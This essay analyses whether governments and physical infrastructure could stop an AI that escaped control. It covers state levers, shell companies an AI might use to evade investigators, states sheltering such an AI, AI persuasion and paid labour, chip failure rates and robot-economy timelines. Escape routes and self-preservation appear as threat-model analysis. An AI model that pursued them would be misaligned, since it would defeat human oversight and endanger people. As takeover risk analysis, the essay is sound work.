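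Bremmer argued in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (2025) that no government could move fast enough to rein in the companies that build advanced AI. In February 2026, the American government moved quickly against one of those companies, but it was asking for fewer restrictions on AI.

The Pentagon was using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on its classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to change the terms. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would restrict military contractors' dealings with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the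 Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

The Pentagon was to have up to six months to replace Claude, which the armed forces reportedly used in the attacks on Iran that began the next day. The government could threaten much of a company's business in an afternoon, but it expected to need half a year to replace its AI, even though a rival was ready to take over.

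The six months allowed for an orderly replacement of Claude, during a quarrel over contract terms, was about twice as long as Iran's 88-day internet blackout. Officials who thought Claude was attacking them would surely have cut it off sooner, but they would then have had to do without it in the middle of whatever they were using it for. If they had only suspected that something was wrong with the model, they might well have kept it running during an orderly replacement.

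The European Commission has broader powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

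A developer that runs a model on its own servers can obey such an order by closing the service to European customers. A recall would have much less effect on an open-weight model such as Mistral's Large 4, because people would keep the copies they had already downloaded. The Commission could still make it risky for legitimate businesses to offer the model, which would leave the remaining copies with hobbyists, criminals and users outside the EU.

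A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, gives the state some control over the electricity supply of new users of 75 megawatts or more, many of which are data centres. They must meet the state utility commission's standards before they connect to the grid, and tell the authorities about their backup generators. Sites that connect after the end of 2025 also need equipment that lets the grid's operators cut their supply during a severe shortage. If a large user wants to take power directly from an existing power station, the commission can refuse or impose conditions.

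The legislators wanted to prevent blackouts, and the law doesn't let anybody cut off a data centre because of what an AI inside it is doing. Its emergency rules also allow large users to switch to their own generators, which relieves the grid as much as shutting down would but leaves the computers running.

Even so, a government can use the approval of new electricity connections to question customers. An electricity company doesn't normally know what its customers' computers are doing, but it can require them to say. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has a separate category for cryptocurrency mining of 50 kilowatts or more, and a customer who misdescribes its use can face extra costs. A similar rule could require the owners of large data centres to list who uses their chips and explain how to shut down one user without the others. Officials in RAND's exercise needed such a list and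 didn't have one.

### Which levers would reach an AI

States have used several levers in these cases, and their effect on an AI depends mainly on whether a lawful firm runs it.

| Lever | Example | If a lawful firm runs the AI | If the AI has no lawful host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | Durov in France | Executives have a strong reason to stop the AI, provided they still can | Police can arrest only the people who help it |
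| Seizure of assets | Starlink's accounts in Brazil | The firm loses money, and the state can take its servers | The state can take any money or servers it finds |
| Licences and approvals | Ant's share sale | The firm can't expand or sell legally without them | The AI has no licence to lose |
| Market access | X in Brazil | The firm loses its customers in that country | The AI can't sell openly, which limits its income |
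| Electricity | Texas's rules, so far only for shortages | The machines stop once backup power runs out | The machines stop if someone knows where they are |

Arrest, fines and the loss of a market work by changing what people want to do, so they put pressure on an AI mainly through the people who run it. Cutting the electricity or seizing the servers is more direct, but the authorities must first find the right building. That is easy with a firm, which has staff, property and an address, and usually tells them where its data centres are.

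An AI with no lawful host escapes most of these controls, but it also lacks most of what makes firms powerful. It can't easily open a bank account, sign a contract for a large data centre or advertise to customers. SeaLand's operators were outside every country's laws but could hardly do any business. An AI that tried to grow as large as Ant would need investors, offices and permits, and each would give some government a degree of control over it.

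An AI might try to work through companies that people had registered for it. Each company would have an address and a director whom the police could arrest, but the AI could abandon that company and use another. Registering a company often takes a few days and very little money, while an investigation can take months. This approach would work for fraud or for renting a few hundred servers. Hiding behind such companies would be much harder when building a data centre that uses as much power as a city, because people handling the permits, bank loans and grid connection would ask who was really in charge.

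These measures are also slow, so they work best against an opponent that stays in place during legal proceedings. An AI that doubled its resources every month would have grown to about two and a half times its original resources during the 39 days X was offline in Brazil, and to 64 times during the six months allowed for replacing Claude. A court can issue a temporary order quickly, but it first has to know whom to address.

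### When a state protects the AI

A state might protect an AI instead of trying to control it or the company behind it, and then the advantages Walt described would help the AI. SeaLand failed partly because it was an old platform and not a real country with its own power stations, phone companies, banks and police. A real country can also refuse to hand people over, as Russia has with the alleged operator of GameOver Zeus.

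A government could have sensible reasons to keep an out-of-control AI running. It might not believe foreign warnings about the AI, especially if they came from a rival. It might think the AI was dangerous but useful in a war it was losing. Or it might already rely on the AI to run its own administration. In a comment on Walt's article, MIT professor Alex Pentland said that China "could not govern so completely" without its dominance in technology. If he is right, the state with the firmest control over its technology firms also has a strong reason to keep their systems running.

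Governments already protect companies in milder ways. Bremmer argues that other countries have become reluctant to act against American technology firms because Washington might retaliate, and that politically favoured firms are "shielded by the state but not accountable to it". In July 2025 the United States sanctioned de Moraes, partly for allegedly suppressing free speech but mainly over his treatment of Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro. It lifted the sanctions that December. De Moraes had won his dispute with X, but the sanctions could still make judges elsewhere more reluctant to suspend an American AI service.

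If a state protected an AI with its police and army, other governments would have few ways to stop the AI. They could refuse to sell chips to the state, sabotage the data centre or go to war. Withholding chips works slowly, as the Huawei case showed, and attacking a country with nuclear weapons could be more dangerous than the AI. The European Commission's new powers wouldn't help, because the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

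The state sheltering the AI could still switch it off, and would have more ways to do so than anyone else. But the decision would rest with a few people who had chosen to protect the AI because they needed it. A president who used it to watch his generals for signs of a coup might fear the generals more than the AI. He would also rely on it to tell him which generals he could trust.

Most governments couldn't offer an AI much. Few countries have large numbers of advanced chips, and a poor state that sheltered a rogue AI would have trouble importing more, or even spare parts for the ones it had. The United States and China could offer a great deal, and if either wanted to keep an AI running, no other country could force it to turn the AI off.

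## Whether AI could do without human hands

Even an AI that the United States or China protected would need people to repair its machines, and it might separately need people to carry out its plans in the physical world. It could get a great deal done through people and still stop working within days if they all disappeared.

Lee's remark that few robots could fix an overhead power line applies to both needs. But people can fix power lines, and an AI might get them to do it.

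### Acting through people

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) consider a rogue AI that still depends on human labour because robots aren't good enough. They think it could gain power anyway by secretly influencing leaders and public opinion, paying people or companies to work for it, or hacking critical infrastructure. They point out that the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely, so an AI that can act only over the internet is less restricted than it seems.

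Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, another online supplement to their book. They add that an AI could blackmail people, trick them or just ask them for help, and compare it to crime bosses who ran their organizations from prison. As early examples, they mention AI models that planned a storytelling event and invited people, and hundreds of people who turned up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist.

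These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. A crime boss in prison has associates outside who already know and fear him, while a newly escaped AI has none. The Halloween crowd came for entertainment, and a person owned the website that advertised the parade.

One example of users defending an AI is ChatGPT-4o, a model that flattered them. When OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI still withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the complaints delayed its removal by about six months. The model hadn't organised the complaints, and an AI that set out to recruit defenders might do better.

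Paying people is probably a more dependable way for an AI to get their help than winning their affection. Lee argued that workers would realise they were building killer robots and report it, but during the Second World War, tens of thousands of people helped to enrich uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and most learned what it was for only when the United States bombed Hiroshima. They were working for their own government in wartime, behind guarded fences, and an AI couldn't easily recreate those conditions. It might not need to, because most of the physical work it would want, such as building data centres and power stations, is ordinary work that people already do for wages.

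An AI could also direct people if an organisation put it in charge of them. Delivery drivers already take jobs from an app without speaking to a manager, and they don't need to like or trust the app. If a company let an AI handle its hiring, purchasing and schedules, the AI would be directing the staff from its first day. The company could withdraw that authority, and the staff could refuse to obey, as La Boétie urged a tyrant's subjects to do. But they would have no reason to refuse instructions that looked like normal business.

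### Persuading donors

An AI without money or an official position would have to rely more on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared leading AI models with unusually persuasive people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The researchers later added a follow-up survey.

In three of the experiments, participants rated how much they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. Each then discussed it in writing with a person or an AI model, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

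The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since most could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics themselves and got about eight hours of paid preparation. Many later returned for coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
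|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did.

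In the fourth experiment, which used real money, participants talked with a canvasser or an AI and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

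Giving a well-known charity 21 pence of money one has just received takes a few seconds, whereas workers have to turn up for months, do difficult or boring jobs and coordinate with each other. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the participants another bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect of either the AI or the canvassers on donations. The AI's effect on political opinions had also shrunk, from 12.9 points to 1.9, typically after about 10 months. An AI that wanted a lasting workforce would therefore have to keep talking to its workers or pay them.

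However, an AI might not need to persuade many people. An official who exempts a data centre from an internet shutdown, or an executive who puts the AI in charge of purchasing, needs to agree only once, so it matters less that the persuasive effect fades. But such people usually have colleagues to consult and time to think. The study participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who wouldn't choose such a conversation may respond differently.

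The experiments are good evidence that an AI could compete with skilled people for support and small sums of money. They provide little evidence about whether it could direct a workforce, which depends more on wages and on who gives it authority.

### How fast a cluster would wear out

An AI that could direct people would still need them to keep its data centre running. Technicians replace failed chips, cables, drives and power supplies. They repair pumps, clean filters and top up coolant. They also test the backup batteries, replace them every few years, run the generators regularly and arrange fuel deliveries.

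Software already does part of the work of keeping AI hardware running. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run on 16,384 H100 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times over 54 days. People had to intervene significantly only three times, and automatic systems handled the rest. These systems can move work off a faulty server, but somebody still has to repair the server or throw it away.

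Meta attributed 148 of those interruptions to faulty chips and 72 to the chips' memory. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* puts the equivalent failure rate at about 9% of the chips per year. A newer log suggests a lower rate. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) recorded 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers during a training job on about 32,000 of Meta's chips, and attributed 214 of the 678 interruptions to the chips and their memory. If each server held eight chips, as is usual, that is roughly 3% of the chips per year.

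Both figures probably overstate how many chips would be lost for good, because a restart fixes some faults. But other operators have seen far higher failure rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. A rate of 5% a month compounds to about 46% a year.

Suppose that nobody repairs anything. If a cluster starts with N0 chips and a fraction f of the remaining chips fails each year, the number left after t years is:

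N(t) = N0(1 − f)^t

For a cluster of 10,000 chips, this gives:

| Failures per year | Chips left after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9,700 | 8,587 | 7,374 | 23 years |
| 9% | 9,100 | 6,240 | 3,894 | 7 years |
| 46% | 5,400 | 459 | 21 | 13 months |

At 9% a year, it would take about 76 years for the cluster to shrink to eight chips, which is enough to run one full copy of Mistral's Large 4. The formula only holds if chips fail at the same rate however old they are, and nobody has run today's chips for long enough to check this. But Goedecke reports that the head of Amazon Web Services claimed in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia started making in 2020. He also cites someone whose university cluster had lost less than 20% of its chips in six years, or under 4% a year.

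The cluster would shrink much faster if one bad chip put a whole server out of use. With eight chips per server and 9% of chips failing each year, only 47% of servers would still have all eight chips working after a year. An AI without technicians would benefit from software that could keep a server running on its remaining chips.

The network equipment would last longer. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba showing that only 0.051% of the switches connecting its servers had critical errors or crashed each month, or about 0.6% a year.

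### Why power and cooling would fail first

Cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues recorded, but it was this reliable because people maintained it. Pumps wear out, filters clog and coolant leaks. Losing one chip reduces a cluster's capacity slightly, but a failed cooling loop can shut down every chip it serves within minutes, so operators install spare pumps. Without repairs, the spares eventually fail too.

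The electricity supply would probably fail even sooner. Grid operators have to match supply to demand continuously, and many power stations need regular deliveries of fuel. If everybody stopped work, most large grids would probably collapse within days. Data centres often store enough diesel to run for a day or two. A site with its own gas turbines could run longer, but only while the pipeline kept its pressure and the turbines needed no repairs.

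A cluster whose chips could last for decades might stop within a week or two of losing its human workers. A smaller cluster with its own solar panels and batteries could keep running for months or years, until something broke that software couldn't work around. Such a site could run a few copies of an AI, but not the millions that would make it powerful.

An AI wouldn't need a complete robot economy to last much longer without people. If it had enough robots to maintain its power and cooling, the slow loss of chips would give it several years to learn how to make new ones. It would eventually need chip factories, as some writers argue, but most of its chips could keep working long after it lost the factories.

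### Where new chips come from

Making a replacement chip is one of the most complicated things people do. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association reported that chip factories use as many as 300 different inputs, including wafers, gases and specialised chemicals, and more than 50 types of equipment. Each input has its own suppliers, and some inputs have only one good source.

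The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print tiny circuit patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. Each machine has about 100,000 parts, and ASML relies on thousands of suppliers. Three companies, two of them in South Korea, make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips use. This memory was the most common cause of interruptions in Meta's newer log.

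*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls Taiwan "central to AI chip production". TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, has more than 80,000 employees, and its supplier ASML has over 40,000. Adding the other suppliers would bring the total to hundreds of thousands of specialised workers, before counting the miners, drivers and electricians they depend on. Nobody seems to have a good count for the whole supply chain.

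TSMC's first factory in Arizona shows how hard it is to move this work. Construction began in 2021, and the company planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed this to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help. Production began in late 2024, more than three years after construction started, even though TSMC already knew how to make the chips and could buy every machine it needed. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* also considers chip factories the main difficulty for a self-sufficient AI, but guesses that the whole infrastructure might take about a year to build. That would require robots to work several times faster than TSMC did, while building a much longer supply chain.

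### What robots could do by 2026

Most existing robots couldn't do a technician's job. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2024 and had installed 542,000 that year. Most are arms bolted to the floor that repeat a few programmed movements. If a part arrives in an unexpected place or the robot breaks down, a person usually has to deal with it.

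Humanoid robots are meant to be more flexible, but there are far fewer of them. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, less than a fifth of the number of people TSMC employs. Many went to laboratories, schools and exhibitions, so even fewer were doing commercial work.

One of the most detailed accounts of humanoid robots at work comes from Figure, an American robotics company. In November 2025 it reported that its robots had spent 11 months at a BMW car factory in South Carolina, where they had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours of work. Figure's targets were to place more than 99% of the parts correctly and to need no human help during a shift. The robots' forearms broke more often than any other part. The robots did real factory work, but only one task at one site, with engineers nearby, and the figures come from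 a company that sells robots.

A success rate of 99% isn't high enough for a robot that has to work alone. If it handles one part a minute, it will make a mistake about every hour and 40 minutes. If a repair takes 100 steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete the repair without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, this rises to 90%. A robot that notices and corrects its mistakes could do much better, and much of the recent progress in robotics has been in this kind of recovery.

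Some robots also rely on people their customers don't see. When the company 1X began taking orders for its home robot, Neo, in October 2025, it said its staff could control the robot remotely for chores it hadn't learned. A demonstration of a robot folding laundry is therefore weak evidence that it can do the job alone, unless the company says nobody was steering it.

Data centres should be easier for robots to work in than homes, because the racks are identical, the floors are flat, and a designer can make every part easy for a machine to grip. Robots may be able to replace most failed servers long before they can mend a power line in a storm, and an AI that depends on the public grid needs both jobs done.

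### A robot economy in months or in decades

Yudkowsky and Soares think software holds robots back more than hardware does. If so, a much more capable AI could quickly make existing robots far more useful. But the broken forearms on robots at BMW suggest that hardware is a problem too, and people still have to build the robots.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects that a wealthy company with superintelligent AI could build a robot economy in months. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in September 2025, he describes how it might do this. The company would buy or partner with car factories and convert them to make robots, which use similar parts and materials to cars. At first it would hire millions of people, many of them unskilled, and an AI would watch through their phones and coach them through each step. The robots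 would then help build more factories, which would make more robots.

To show that physics allows very fast growth, he points out that grass doubles in a few weeks and algae in a few hours, using little more than sunlight and water. But these examples only set an upper limit on how fast growth could be. Grass can copy itself because every blade contains all the machinery it needs, which took evolution billions of years to develop. A robot contains chips, magnets and bearings that come from different factories, so the robot economy can't double faster than the slowest of those factories can.

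*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes three stages of industrial growth driven by AI. First, AI directs human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and the stock of robots and factories might double about once a year with current physical technology. Eventually, very small machines might copy themselves within days or weeks.

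How soon an AI could do without human hands depends heavily on how fast the number of robots grows. If it needed 10 million robots to replace the people who maintain it, getting there from the 13,000 humanoids shipped in 2025 would take nearly 10 years if the number doubled every year, or nearly 10 months if it doubled every month. The 10 million is only an illustration, but a target ten times larger would add just over three doublings.

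Kokotajlo compares the conversion of factories to a wartime economy, and the Second World War gives a rough idea of how long that takes. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber factory in Michigan in the spring of 1941. The factory finished its first complete bomber in the autumn of 1942, but didn't reach its peak of about one an hour until 1944. The country was at war for most of that time, money was hardly a constraint, and Ford already had a working design. Better planning might have saved a year or more, since Ford had trouble with tooling, housing and staff turnover, but it seems unlikely that planning alone could have cut three years to three months.

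Others expect the change to take longer. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) thinks an AI population that could survive and grow without people is plausible within five to ten years. In her discussion with Lee in Asterisk, she says this includes running its own mines, chip factories and power stations. Lee's median estimate was 50 years.

Kokotajlo's forecast of months starts when superintelligent AI exists. Cotra and Lee count from today, so their estimates include the time needed to develop the AI. Kokotajlo put his median date for artificial general intelligence at 2029, so he and Cotra may expect self-sufficient AI at around the same date. Their disagreement with Lee is much larger, and is mostly about whether greater intelligence can speed up construction, testing and repair.

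Even Cotra's estimate would require robots to improve a great deal and be built in large numbers. The evidence so far fits a period of years better than one of months, but it is too limited to rule out a sudden acceleration, because nobody has seen what a much more capable AI could do with a car factory.

### Why dependence makes extinction harder than domination

AI Impacts calls killing everyone "suicide" for an AI that still needs people to run the power grid. According to The Sociable, a RAND study of whether AI could cause human extinction concluded that, to kill everyone with a disease, an AI would need to have that goal, to act physically through human helpers or capable robots, and to survive without people to maintain it. Vermeer, who led the study, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he worried more about pandemics and nuclear war than about AI.

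The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI wouldn't have to hurry, because people would probably never regain control of it once they had lost it. It could keep people alive while they built its robots and kill them afterwards. If this is right, an AI's dependence on people would only delay their extinction.

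The delay could still be useful. People can stop work while they are still building the robots, and because millions of robots are hard to hide, they would be able to see their position getting worse. But they would have to act while the robots were making them richer, and the AI could use the time to make resistance harder.

Dependence on human workers does much less to prevent an AI from dominating people. A ruler needs workers alive and obedient, and an AI that controlled the payroll, the police and the news could keep technicians at work without robots. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that AIs wouldn't have to be much more intelligent than people, because they might come to outnumber people and control more resources, and would then have the advantage if they acted together. Running that many AIs would take a great many chips, so people would first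 have to build the data centres, which they are already doing for commercial reasons.

An AI's need for workers protects some people more than others. It would need electricians, miners and chip engineers, along with the farmers, doctors and teachers who support them, but it might have no use for billions of other people. The supply chain is so large and tangled that killing many people would probably disrupt it badly. That protection depends on the AI being unsure whom it could do without, and it might learn which people those are.

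Bengio and colleagues consider whether people and AIs that depend on each other could strike a deal. They think it could hold while neither side was sure of winning a fight, much as nuclear powers avoid attacking each other. But an AI that put its own survival first would probably keep to the deal only until it could do without people. On this view, each improvement in robots weakens people's bargaining position, even if nobody builds robots for that purpose.

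The argument that an AI wouldn't destroy the people it depends on holds only if the AI wants to survive and judges its needs correctly. An AI might believe its robots could run a power station, and discover too late that they lacked the operators' unwritten knowledge. If it thought people were about to shut it down, it might not have time to test the robots first.

An AI might also not care whether it survived. It could pursue a goal it expected to achieve before its power failed, or follow instructions from someone who wanted everyone dead. Bengio and colleagues expect many AIs to try to preserve themselves, and that tendency gives people some protection from an AI that needs them, but not from one that only has to run for another week.
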